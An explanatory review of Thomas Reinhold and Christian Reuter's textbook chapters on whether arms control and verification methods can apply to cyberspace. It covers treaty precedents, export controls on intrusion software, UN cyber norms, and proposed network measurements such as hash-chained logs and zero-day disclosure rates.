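# Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter on applying arms control to cyberspace

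## The two chapters and the arms control they start from

Arms control covers the agreements and restraints by which states limit weapons or military activity to make war less likely or less destructive. Most of its tools were developed for objects that inspectors can find and count, such as missiles, tanks and nerve-agent shells. In 2019, the German researchers Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter published two textbook chapters on whether those tools also work in cyberspace, meaning computer networks and the software and data on them. They concluded that most established measures fail for software, but outsiders could still measure and check some of the activity in networks.

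Reinhold is a computer scientist who works on arms control for cyber weapons. He began a doctorate under Reuter in 2018 and joined the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt in 2023, according to the institute's staff page, *Dr Thomas Reinhold*. Reuter is professor of Science and Technology for Peace and Security at the Technical University of Darmstadt and edited the book that contains the chapters.

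Reuter (2019), in the preface to *Information Technology for Peace and Security*, explained that few textbooks combined computer science with research on peace and security. The book's 19 chapters, by 27 authors, are meant to fill that gap for students of both fields. The arms control chapter is chapter 10 in both the 2019 edition and the second edition of 2024. The verification chapter moved from chapter 12 to chapter 11. Both are teaching texts that report no experiments, and their claims rest on reasoning from treaties and from the way networks work.

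### What arms control is for

In *Arms Control and its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2019) use a broad definition of arms control from G. den Dekker's 2004 article on arms control law. The definition covers treaties, informal arrangements and unilateral measures, provided that they limit weapons or military operations for the sake of a stable balance.

Reinhold and Reuter give arms control three aims, taken from a 2006 German textbook by Harald Müller and Niklas Schörnig. The main aim is to prevent war by slowing arms races and reducing the temptation to strike first. The second is to limit death and destruction if war happens anyway, especially from weapons that kill on a large scale. The third is to save money that states would otherwise spend on arms.

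Arms control does not require disarmament. If one state has 400 tanks, its neighbour has 600, and both accept a ceiling of 700, each may build more, but each also knows where the other will stop and has less reason to fear a secret build-up. Reinhold and Reuter make the general point that a limit above current stocks can steady a military balance. Other limits do cut arsenals. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped heavy weapons on the continent, and large reductions followed.

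States have four kinds of tool for these aims. They can make their forces more transparent to one another. They can limit the number of weapons or qualities such as a missile's range and payload. They can restrict the spread (proliferation) of weapons, parts and know-how. They can also agree on verification, the practical checks that each party uses to find out whether the others are keeping the agreement. Reinhold and Reuter warn that these tools are not always compatible and that the right choice depends on how tense relations are. For instance, a government that wants its rivals to overestimate its arsenal may accept a limit on its weapons but resist letting inspectors count them.

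Where mistrust between states is high, arms control usually starts with transparency through confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps to reduce mistrust, such as sharing information or naming contact points. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, a Cold War forum of both blocs, introduced them. Reinhold and Reuter explain the need for these measures with "double contingency", an idea from the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann. Each government sees the other only from outside, has to guess at its intentions, and knows that the other is guessing too. With little official contact, both prepare for the worst. Talks on a narrow technical matter can interrupt this cycle. Rival governments could discuss how to guard weapons against accidents even when they agreed on little else, since every state wants to protect its population from its own arsenal. Such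 talks often led to talks about the arsenals themselves.

Progress in arms control is slow, and states can undo it. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of nuclear testing. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited all tests except those underground, which made new weapon designs harder to test but did not limit existing arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 went much further. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, and all parties agreed to pursue nuclear disarmament. All parties also kept the right to civilian nuclear energy, with the International Atomic Energy Agency checking that none of them diverted it to weapons.

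The arms control chapter also contains a table of thirteen forms of arms control, which fall fairly naturally into four groups. Some restrict where forces may be and how they may behave there, through demilitarised zones, defensive force structures or limits on manoeuvres. Others cap the number of weapons, require their destruction, ban their export or license dealers. A third group restricts how weapons are used, by ruling out first use, attacks on civilian targets or use by certain actors. The rest, including verification, produce information and contact between governments. For cyberspace, the important distinction is between rules on weapons and rules on use, because a cap requires weapons that can be counted. A ban on attacking hospitals avoids that problem, although someone still has to establish who carried out an attack.

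### What verification needs

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, begin with the principle that states must keep the agreements they make. States are sovereign, and for the most part no higher authority exists that could hold them to their word as a court holds a company to a contract. So the parties check on one another, or they appoint an organisation to do it. The authors call the whole arrangement a verification regime, a term they develop from the political scientist Robert Keohane's work on international institutions, and give it four parts:

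1. the agreement itself;
2. the rules that follow from it, such as thresholds, binding instructions or forbidden activities;
3. the practical measures that the parties, or a body they appoint, may use to check compliance;
4. optionally, an authority that decides whether a party has complied, and the consequences that states accept if they break the rules.

Three treaties from the chapters differ most in the practical measures.

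The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, is the model of arms control by counting and inspecting weapons. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Reinhold and Reuter point out that it covered missiles and launchers but not the nuclear explosives. This made inspection easier, because a missile on its launcher is large enough for a satellite to photograph.

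To verify compliance, the two sides first gave each other a database of their missiles, with technical details, which the US Department of Defense notes they had to update every six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, inspectors visited the declared sites between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect to check the inventory. They then watched the other side blow up its missiles, burn the rocket stages or cut the airframes in half. For the first three years, each party could also make up to 20 inspections a year at short notice. Neither was allowed to hide missiles from the other's satellites.

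According to the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates of a former missile plant in each country, at Magna in Utah and Votkinsk in Russia, and checked the vehicles that came out to make sure that nobody built replacement missiles. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two states had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Reinhold and Reuter write that peace researchers value the INF checks because they were specific, practical and measurable while still respecting each side's security interests.

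The treaty's right to on-site inspection expired in May 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. According to the Arms Control Association, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, thought Russia had cheated by combining two kinds of test. It first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. In his account, each test was legal alone, but together they produced a forbidden weapon. If this US account is right, a state could obey the letter of each provision and still get what the treaty banned, even though the rule covered large physical objects and set a clear numerical threshold.

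Chemical weapons are a harder case, because many of the materials and plants also serve civilian industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore has a detailed Verification Annex, which specifies who may inspect, which measurements they may make, how they take, handle and analyse samples, and how they report the results. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a standing inspectorate in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Its staff visit industrial plants and military and civilian laboratories, monitor the production of critical chemicals, count equipment, and look for prohibited means of delivery.

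Some owners of chemical weapons, including the United States, were still destroying their stocks after 2012, the latest date the convention allowed. In *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) add that the inspectorate reported the destruction of the last declared stocks in the summer of 2023. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention puts the total at 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents from eight states. Inspectors can confirm that a government destroyed the stocks it declared, but they cannot rule out undeclared stocks by doing so.

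The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no provisions for checking that they comply. In the authors' scheme, it has an agreement and rules but no practical measures to support them. Negotiations to add a protocol with declarations and inspections failed in 2001. The parties set up a new working group in 2022. Its seven topics include compliance and verification, according to CBW Events, a publication that follows the convention's meetings. The group's tenth session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*.

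CBW Events acknowledges that the biological convention still has no formal verification arrangements, but argues that biological weapons did not become as widespread over the past half-century as many commentators had feared, and gives the convention a large share of the credit. This is hard to reconcile with the arms control chapter's claim that a treaty's stability depends on wide acceptance of its rules and trustworthy procedures for checking them. The biological ban has lasted about fifty years without such procedures, while the INF Treaty collapsed after 31 years despite having some of the most thorough ever negotiated. The claim still holds in a weaker form, because checks give a suspicious government evidence, but they cannot create the political will to stay in a treaty.

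For judging a single verification measure, the authors again turn to Müller and Schörnig, who name four properties that make states willing to accept one:

- It is appropriate: it suits the context and concentrates on the items that the treaty regulates.
- It is practicable, and it can detect violations.
- It is adequate for judging how serious a violation is in military terms.
- It is effective, in that neither technical obstacles nor political intentions stop it from recognising a violation.

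The monitoring at the Votkinsk gate does well on all four tests. It covered one product at one factory and needed little more than people and measuring equipment. Inspectors would have recognized a new missile as a missile, and everyone understood its military importance. The treaty itself provided for inspectors at the gate. The tests are less precise as a general standard. Two of them overlap, since both concern whether the measure detects violations, and none sets a limit on how often a measure can miss a violation and still be worth having. They work better as questions to ask about a proposal than as criteria it must pass.

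All these treaties deal with weapons that states already had. Preventive arms control tries to regulate or limit technologies that could endanger international peace while they are still in research and development, before armed forces come to depend on them. Reinhold and Reuter think this approach is useful for cyberspace, where much about the weapons and their effects remains uncertain.

### Terms from computing

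A cyber weapon here means software made or used to damage, disrupt or secretly enter another party's computer systems. The term has no agreed legal definition. Dual-use goods or knowledge serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, vaccine makers need biological agents that a weapons programme could misuse. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software or hardware. A zero-day is a flaw that is not yet publicly known, or an exploit for such a flaw.

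Attribution means establishing who carried out a cyber operation. Klaus-Peter Saalbach, who wrote the chapter on it in Reuter's 2019 volume, divides it into two steps, first assigning an attack to a particular attacker or group and then finding out who that attacker is in the real world. Attribution matters legally because a state that wants to invoke its right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter has to know who attacked it.

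## Why limits and inspections are hard to apply to software, and what states agreed instead

Suppose two rival states sign one treaty limiting each side to 100 missiles and another limiting each side to 100 exploits. Inspectors could check the missiles using methods from the INF Treaty. To see what would work for the exploits, Reinhold and Reuter review the principles behind such checks, which they take from the Hamburg physicist Götz Neuneck. Treaties restrict where weapons may be, how many a state may hold and who may buy them, or they set a threshold for a measurable property such as a missile's range. Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds are the most likely of these to carry over to computer networks.

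### Location, number and trade

Rules on location work for missiles because a missile is in one place and a satellite can photograph it. An exploit, however, is a file that its owner can send abroad in seconds, and a cloud service may split it up and store the parts on machines in several countries. Satellites can find the data centre, but they cannot show what its computers are running. Reinhold and Reuter stress that permitted and prohibited activity would differ in the software and its use, while the hardware would look the same.

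Inspectors could ask to search the computers themselves. Reinhold and Reuter consider this hardly practical, partly because of hidden volumes, which are encrypted stores that look like free space on a disk. Only someone with the right program and password can detect and open them. Finding nothing on a disk is therefore very weak evidence that nothing is there, whereas finding a hangar empty is good evidence that it contains no missile.

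Reinhold and Reuter argue that counting fails for software because anyone can duplicate data and the copy works as well as the original. A state with 100 exploits in the morning could have 10,000 copies by the evening. That makes a count of copies useless, but a treaty could count distinct exploits instead, an option Reinhold and Reuter do not consider. The parties would then have to agree whether a program that uses three flaws in a row is one exploit or three. The total would also be a poor measure of military strength, since a single exploit may work against every computer that has the flaw, whereas a missile hits one target.

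Declaring the stock would be harder still. The INF Treaty began with an exchange of databases. Sharing a missile's serial number does not weaken the missile, but a government that learns which flaw an exploit uses can repair it. For a similar reason, the 2019 edition of the arms control chapter called cyber weapons "one-shot weapons", since using one reveals the flaw and defenders can then close it. In the 2024 edition, Reinhold and Reuter apply the phrase mainly to zero-days. The narrower claim is better. Burgers and Robinson (2018), who reject cyber arms control altogether in *Keep Dreaming*, note that businesses, governments and operators of critical infrastructure leave flaws unrepaired for years or even decades, so many exploits still work after they are discovered. But zero-days are the exploits a state would most want to keep, and describing them to a rival would risk losing them.

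The third principle, control of trade, depends on goods that customs officers can stop. Regulators can monitor the particular materials, equipment and delivery systems used for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but exploits can be sent abroad without a physical shipment. Burgers and Robinson recall that in the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Philip Zimmermann then published the complete source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which any buyer abroad could scan and turn back into working software. Another programmer, Adam Back, printed encryption code on T-shirts.

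An exploit can also spread against its owner's will. Neuneck (2019), in *More Responsibility for Cyberspace*, cites EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. The agency still had its own copy, so a count of its stock would have shown nothing missing. Repairs can also spread exploits or, as Burgers and Robinson put it, "defending against cyber arms is cyber arms proliferation". When Apple issues a security update for the iPhone, researchers immediately compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw, which can lead to a new exploit against phones still running the old version.

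### What an inspector could conclude from a find

Even if the inspectors found 101 exploits on a defence ministry's computers, the ministry could reply that it used some of them to test its own networks. Security specialists routinely do this with penetration-testing tools, which attack a system to find its weak points. Reinhold and Reuter conclude that finding such tools would not prove a violation. The same difficulty prevents a treaty from banning only offensive software, because defenders need the attackers' tools.

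Intangibility looks like a deeper obstacle to arms control for software than dual use. If exploits were physical objects with civilian uses, they would resemble the chemicals that inspectors based in The Hague already monitor, which are difficult but manageable to control with declarations, samples and visits. If exploits were still files but had only military uses, finding an undeclared one would prove a breach, but inspectors could never be confident that they had found them all. Arms control has decades of experience with dual use and much less with weapons that can be multiplied easily. The nearest precedent is biological weapons, since a small culture can grow into a large stock, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections.

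The authors suggest one possible exception to the dual-use problem: "hand-crafted" software built solely for attacks. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, comes close, because code for wrecking a particular kind of centrifuge has no obvious use in an ordinary security test. But Neuneck describes Stuxnet as a carrier with a payload, built in modules so that it could be used against different targets. The exception may therefore cover the payload but not the carrier. It also doesn't solve the problem of intangibility, since inspectors would still have to find the file.

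Reinhold and Reuter expect such software to become more common as companies respond to military demand, but they point out that the great majority of past attacks, including those by suspected state actors, used off-the-shelf tools. They cite Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which deals largely with crime against organisations and is therefore weak evidence of what armed forces keep in reserve.

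A ban on certain uses would depend instead on attribution, and attackers can route an operation through the computers of uninvolved people. Burgers and Robinson give the example of Solar Sunrise, the investigation of a series of break-ins at US government institutions during the Clinton presidency. Officials suspected Iraq for several days, but the intruders turned out to be four teenagers: two Americans, a Canadian and an Israeli. This was a dangerous mistake for a government deciding whether to retaliate, but the investigators eventually found the right people. A treaty body that only had to report on compliance could take longer to identify the attacker.

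### The attempt to control "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states, has already tried to control trade in such tools. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods, control their export under national laws and exchange trade data twice a year. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list, largely because governments had used surveillance products against their own citizens.

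To meet the definition, software must be designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal course so that the program carries out instructions from outside. Reinhold and Reuter observe that this describes what the software does and largely ignores how much harm it could cause or where someone uses it. Many of the 100 exploits in the imagined treaty would qualify, and so would identical copies at a security company.

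*Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) suggests that the definition is both too wide and too narrow. Read literally, it could cover vulnerability scanners and perhaps computer forensics tools. Yet it misses many exploits, because a flaw in a program's logic can let an attacker in without any outside instructions. The drafters exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software that protects copyright. There is also a general exemption for software in the public domain, so, oddly, an exploit may escape the control if its author publishes it for everyone, but not if the author sells it to a single buyer.

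Each Wassenaar member decides how to enforce the list. Germany, for example, generally allows exports to EU and NATO countries, but for exports to other countries it examines the buyer, the purpose and the political situation. Members cannot veto one another's exports, as they could under COCOM, the Western Cold War system that Wassenaar replaced. In 2019, China and Israel were not members.

The conflict with security researchers came in May 2015, when the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to implement the 2013 text. The draft explicitly covered penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Google objected that the rules were dangerously broad and vague and would burden companies that pay outsiders to find flaws in their products. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, feared they would harm security research, and firms such as FireEye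 and Synack formed a coalition against the draft. The department withdrew it in July. Human rights organisations, by contrast, had been among the strongest supporters of the 2013 controls.

The United States reopened the text at the Wassenaar meeting of December 2016, and the list now exempts vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. According to Ruohonen and Kimppa, the US had wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software entirely, but the concept stayed. They still consider the boundary unclear, since the same exploit may be exempt in one situation and controlled in another. The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021, with a licence exception for much security work.

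Reinhold and Reuter think Wassenaar could serve as a blueprint for a global system if states adopt uniform export laws and put them under an international body. These changes would address the uneven enforcement but would not change the definition that the American dispute was about.

### The political obstacles

Governments also disagree about what they would be controlling, whereas Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 on what a missile was, despite their distrust. Proposals from European states and the United States usually deal with technical infrastructure and recognise freedom of speech. A 2011 proposal to the United Nations by Russia, China and other states emphasised each state's right to regulate information circulating on its territory, which Reinhold and Reuter warn could include censorship. Neuneck adds that Russia prefers the word "information" to "cyber" and worries especially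 about foreign influence on its population. One side in a negotiation might therefore want controls on exploits while the other wants controls on news sites.

A second difficulty is the lack of a body that all sides would trust. The organisations that have shaped the internet's technical development, such as ICANN and the Internet Engineering Task Force, do not represent the community of states. Attempts to transfer their tasks to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, have failed. An international investigator of cyber attacks would also need samples of the malware and sensitive records from the victim's systems. Few governments would give a rival's experts material that reveals their own weaknesses in such detail.

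States have no agreed classification of cyber weapons either, although Reinhold and Reuter later proposed one. Some definitions depend on the attacker's choice of target and intended damage. In the 2024 edition, Reinhold and Reuter object that investigators can judge these only after an attack, which is too late for a treaty meant to limit weapons in advance. They argue that without common categories, governments cannot tell what a stable balance would look like, so governments prepare for the worst and build more weapons.

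### What states agreed instead

The steps Reinhold and Reuter found promising avoid most of these problems because they do not limit the number of weapons. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended voluntary norms for state behavior. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, attack another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. They should also try to prevent the spread of malicious tools. Most of these norms restrict use, so checking compliance requires attributing attacks but not counting exploits.

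The next group ended in 2017 without a consensus, mainly because its members could not agree on how international law governs responses to cyber attacks. Reinhold and Reuter were therefore right in 2019 to call the 2015 group the last successful one. The 2024 edition repeats this and still counts five groups, but both statements were out of date by then. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six. The sixth group adopted a consensus report in May 2021 that reaffirmed the 2015 norms and explained how states could put them into practice. Omitting it makes the UN talks look more stagnant than they were.

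The 2021 report grew out of a split between Russia and the United States, which submitted competing proposals to the General Assembly in October 2018. Russia proposed a working group open to all states, and the United States proposed another group of experts. Both went ahead. A second open working group then met until 11 July 2025, when it agreed to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. The group's final report still describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* welcomes the fact that states avoided negotiating a new binding treaty. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, also regards the permanent forum as progress, but argues that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced the work on norms.

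The old disagreements continued when the Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. NAIIS's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. China presented a position paper that added "digital sovereignty" to its earlier principle of cyber sovereignty, according to a July 2026 report by the Hindi service of CRI, the Chinese state broadcaster.

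Delegates spent much of the week on procedure and shared worries. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, records complaints that some states had blocked outside organisations from taking part. Delegates named ransomware, attacks on undersea cables and the spread of commercial intrusion tools among the main threats, and worried that AI speeds up the search for vulnerabilities. Two smaller groups will discuss threats to critical infrastructure and the skills states need to protect it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

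The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), successor to the Cold War conference that introduced confidence-building measures, took a more practical approach. In 2013 and 2016, its members agreed to name contact points for cyber incidents, update the details every year and report changes within 30 days. They also agreed to consult one another and share information on threats. The measures are voluntary and do not cover military preparations, but Reinhold and Reuter value them because they keep rival governments talking. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, since calling a contact point soon shows whether anyone answers. The United Nations now has its own worldwide directory of contact points. The July session discussed it at length, and Russia asked for improvements to it despite its interest in binding rules.

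The European Commission proposed uniform export controls in 2016, and the European Parliament adopted its position in 2018. The draft covered tools for secretly entering a system to monitor it, extract data or damage it. It also included a "catch-all" clause that would have let authorities control unlisted products. The chapter's 2024 edition still presents this as a proposal, but the EU adopted a new dual-use regulation in 2021. The regulation kept a catch-all clause for surveillance products that might be used for repression. Its definition of cyber-surveillance items covers covert surveillance of people but no longer mentions damage to systems. This makes the regulation more of a human rights measure and less of an arms control measure than the draft was.

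### Two other readings of the obstacles

Burgers and Robinson accept nearly all of the technical premises. They too regard exploits as dual-use goods that nobody can trace reliably. They add that a state that restricts its own cyber industry loses income and drives its specialists abroad, but gains little safety because attacks come from everywhere. An agreement among many states would fail because each could cheat with little risk of exposure. They point to the US government's internal procedure for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. In 2014 the White House promised to use this procedure to reduce the stockpile of undisclosed flaws. They say documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017 showed that the agencies had overridden or ignored it. If a government cannot enforce such a rule on its own agencies, foreign inspectors are unlikely to succeed.

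This is a strong case against a cap of 100 exploits, but a weaker one against everything else that Reinhold and Reuter count as arms control. Burgers and Robinson include the use of weapons in their definition of control, but their objections mostly concern development, stockpiles and trade. A contact point can still work when somebody cheats elsewhere. Burgers and Robinson also infer too quickly that an agreement without reliable checks has no effect. The ban on biological weapons is a counterexample. Their conclusion is milder than their title. They ask for new concepts suited to a digital environment, which is roughly what Reinhold and Reuter set out to find.

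Neuneck's view is closer to Reinhold and Reuter's, but he is not entirely independent of them, because the principles they test come from his earlier work and he and Reinhold belonged to the same Hamburg institute in 2019. He doubts that existing arms control could translate directly into a ban on cyber weapons, because they are intangible and their effects vary so much. He also calls the problem of attribution almost insoluble. Yet he thinks future investigators of cyber incidents could learn from the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, and he proposes a joint UN glossary as a first step.

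Neuneck's most concrete evidence is a 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping on cyber espionage. He writes that Chinese attacks on the United States declined afterward, but he gives no figures, and the decline may have had other causes. If the understanding contributed, two rivals restrained a particular use of software without counting or inspecting any of it. Neuneck doubts such deals can stop states from arming, and puts more weight on shared terms and open military doctrines. Reinhold and Reuter instead look for properties of networks that outsiders can measure.

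## What the authors proposed to measure, and what it could show

Reinhold and Reuter base their own proposal on thresholds. A state may own a technology and breaks the agreement only if it uses more of it than the parties allowed. This suits dual-use goods. Inspectors would need a quantity they can measure and a limit that both sides accept, but they would no longer have to find every copy of a file or decide whether it is a weapon.

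The quantity measured also has to correspond to the danger. The INF Treaty could use range because a missile's range determines which cities it can reach. The hard part of the proposal is finding something to measure in a computer network that indicates the danger as well as range does for missiles.

Reinhold and Reuter argue that cyberspace has one advantage over land, sea, air and space, which is that people made it. Committees such as the Internet Engineering Task Force write the rules by which computers exchange data, and "at least in theory" they could write new ones that make military activity easier to see. Reinhold and Reuter make little use of this idea, and at the end of the chapter they ask their students which principles of the internet ought to change. They limit themselves to measures that observe networks from outside and leave the existing equipment alone, because governments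 are more likely to accept those. Their caution is reasonable, since many networks still use the internet's old address system although engineers standardised a successor in the 1990s.

### The size of a facility

The first set of measurements concerns the size of a computing facility:

- its electricity supply and current consumption;
- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces;
- its bandwidth, meaning how much data its lines can carry per second, and the actual flow;
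- the number and capacity of its connections to outside networks;
- the number of staff needed to maintain it.

An inspector can use these measurements to estimate roughly how much computing a site can do. Readings over months or years are more useful than a single one because they show whether the site is growing. Most data centres already record power, cooling and data flow for their own purposes, so inspectors would mainly need copies they can trust. The measurements are not very intrusive, since a power meter does not reveal the content of a computation. Inspectors can also partly check the measurements against one another. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a site that under-reports its power would also have to hide its cooling. Processor and storage capacity would be more informative, but measuring them requires access to the machines.

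In the 2019 edition, Reinhold and Reuter said that measurements of size could not show the day-to-day use of a system or clandestine operations. The 2024 edition leaves this out, although the measurements are the same. *Trust but Verify* (2022), a chapter in a book on cyber peace, objects that cyber weapons do not need the large physical infrastructure of a nuclear programme and are far too easy to keep secret. This objection is strong when a few people with laptops write and launch one exploit, but weaker for a long campaign against many targets, which requires offices, staff and good network connections.

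The authors' one real example is such a campaign. In a footnote, they write that analysts at the security company Mandiant monitored the growth of network bandwidth in Beijing, which strengthened their conclusion that the Chinese army had a cyber unit there. But Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) places the unit, known as Unit 61398, in Shanghai. Its evidence about the unit's network was an internal China Telecom memo that Mandiant found online, in which the state-owned operator discussed the unit's request to run fibre-optic cable through the company's ducts. The analysts also identified a 12-storey building from 2007, which they estimated could hold about 2,000 people, and inferred that the unit employed hundreds or perhaps thousands.

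This evidence showed that a large, well-connected unit existed. To link it to the theft of data from at least 141 organisations, Mandiant needed evidence of use. Its analysts observed the intruders logging in to their attack servers 1,905 times from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them in China. The analysts traced the group to four networks in Shanghai, two of which served the district where the unit was based. Even then, Mandiant allowed for one unlikely alternative, a separate, well-funded group working just outside the unit's gates. The example supports using size to find facilities worth watching, but not to establish what the people inside are doing.

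Size thresholds also loosen as computers become more efficient. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a 10-kilowatt limit per facility but do not say how quickly it would loosen. Suppose that computers double the work they do per unit of electricity every two years. After ten years, a 10-kilowatt facility could do 32 times as much work as at the start. To hold computing power constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 310 watts, less than some desktop computers draw. If efficiency doubled only every three years, the limit would still have to fall to about 1 kilowatt. Power meters don't measure efficiency, so the parties would need to agree on a schedule of cuts in advance or renegotiate the limit regularly. States with older equipment would have good reason to resist steep cuts.

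Ten kilowatts is also a generous limit, enough to run 25 servers at 400 watts each. An attacker can use other people's servers as well. Mandiant counted at least 937 servers that the group used to direct its operations, at 849 IP addresses in 13 countries. Of those addresses, 109 belonged to organisations in the United States, and a meter in Shanghai would not have recorded the electricity used there.

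### Traffic in and out of a network

The second set of measurements concerns use: connection metadata, the use of anonymisation services and of exploits for known flaws. Reinhold and Reuter point out that IT security departments already monitor all three. These departments use their tools to detect intruders, and a treaty body could use the same tools to detect prohibited outgoing activity. Dual use helps arms control here because the necessary technology already exists and has civilian buyers.

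Metadata, like the outside of an envelope, includes the addresses of sender and recipient, along with the amount of data and the time. Network equipment already processes metadata to deliver the data, so monitoring only requires storing it. To protect individuals, the authors suggest storing only the part of each address that identifies the network, not the part that identifies the computer. An inspector could then see that a ministry had exchanged data with a foreign company, but not whose computer was involved.

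Large thefts should stand out in such records. The group that Mandiant tracked took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation in ten months, or roughly 20 gigabytes a day. But attackers usually work through rented or hijacked computers, so the army's log would show a connection to one of those computers and not to the victim. Sabotage is harder to notice because a destructive command may contain less data than a photograph.

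Tor, the best-known anonymisation service, hides the origin of a connection by passing traffic through a chain of relays. Reinhold and Reuter identify the entry points as its weakness. A monitor at the edge of a ministry's network can recognise connections to known Tor relays, and statistical analysis of traffic patterns can often detect Tor even when it resembles ordinary web browsing. The inspector learns that somebody used Tor, but not what they used it for. Parties could ban Tor from declared military networks, which would at least give the inspector a clear rule to apply, although an officer could avoid the ban by using a private internet connection.

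Detecting exploits is the most intrusive measure because it requires reading the content of passing data. "Deep packet inspection" software compares that content with patterns of attacks on flaws listed in public catalogues such as the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures database. This helps with the problem of dual use, since a ministry can hardly claim to be testing its own network when it is sending the exploit to a foreign power company.

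The method has large gaps, however. Reinhold and Reuter acknowledge that attackers can encode an exploit so that common detectors miss it. Ordinary encryption, which now protects most web traffic, also hides the content from anyone without the keys. And nobody has a detection pattern for a flaw that is still secret (a zero-day). The authors reply that most attacks use known flaws, but monitoring might change that. A state that knows inspectors look for known exploits has a reason to use zero-days, or to attack from an unmonitored network.

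### Logs that reveal tampering

The state under suspicion would hold all these records, so the other parties need to know that it has not rewritten them. Reinhold and Reuter propose logs in which each entry depends on the one before. This is an old idea in computer security that blockchains also use. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second text with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

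Here is a log with three entries. The fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Fingerprint of the previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, 2 megabytes sent to network A | none | 7c1 |
| 2 | 09:05, 900 megabytes received from network B | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 09:10, 1 megabyte sent to network A | e40 | 92b |

Suppose a ministry wants to hide the large transfer and changes 900 megabytes to 9. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, 5d8, but entry 3 still contains e40. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will notice the mismatch. If the ministry deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 refers to an entry that no longer exists.

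The ministry could continue the forgery by writing 5d8 into entry 3 and calculating a new fingerprint for that entry too. The log would then be consistent again, and only someone who had already received 92b could tell that it was false. The chain exposes an alteration only to someone who already holds a copy of the log or its last fingerprint, so Reinhold and Reuter's claim that it "prevents any alteration" is too strong. The ministry could easily make such checks possible by sending the other parties its latest fingerprint every hour, without showing them the entries. A blockchain whose participants all hold copies has the same effect, although the authors warn that it needs considerably more processing and storage.

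Fingerprints do not help with events that nobody recorded. The authors suggest adding a fingerprint of the logging program's own code to the chain, so that inspectors can check for manipulation. This would show whether the program was the one the ministry declared, but not whether all traffic passed through it. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on watching the gate because a missile was too large to smuggle out in a car, but a ministry could add a second internet connection for no more than the price of a mobile phone contract. Inspectors could find large omissions, but probably not small ones, by comparing the log with the total data flow from the first set of measurements or with records from the network at the other end.

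### How long to keep the records

Once a zero-day flaw becomes public, inspectors may find earlier attacks that used it by searching stored traffic records. To show how long this might take, Reinhold and Reuter cite *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, an American research institute. Ablon and Bogart examined more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which a group of exploit developers had shared. Using 127 of these, they estimated that a zero-day remains out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after its initial discovery, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter remained out of public view for more than nine and a half years. They also found that others discover and disclose about 5.7% of a given stockpile of zero-days within a year.

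Either figure can be used to estimate roughly what an inspector would catch. If zero-days become public at a constant rate, the share made public within *t* years is 1 − e^(−t/6.9) using the average life, and 1 − 0.943^t using the yearly figure. The table applies these formulas to zero-days used on the day the records begin.

| Records kept for | Share made public, from the 6.9-year average | Share made public, from 5.7% a year |
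|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 6% |
| 5 years | 52% | 25% |
| 6.9 years | 63% | 33% |
| 10 years | 77% | 44% |
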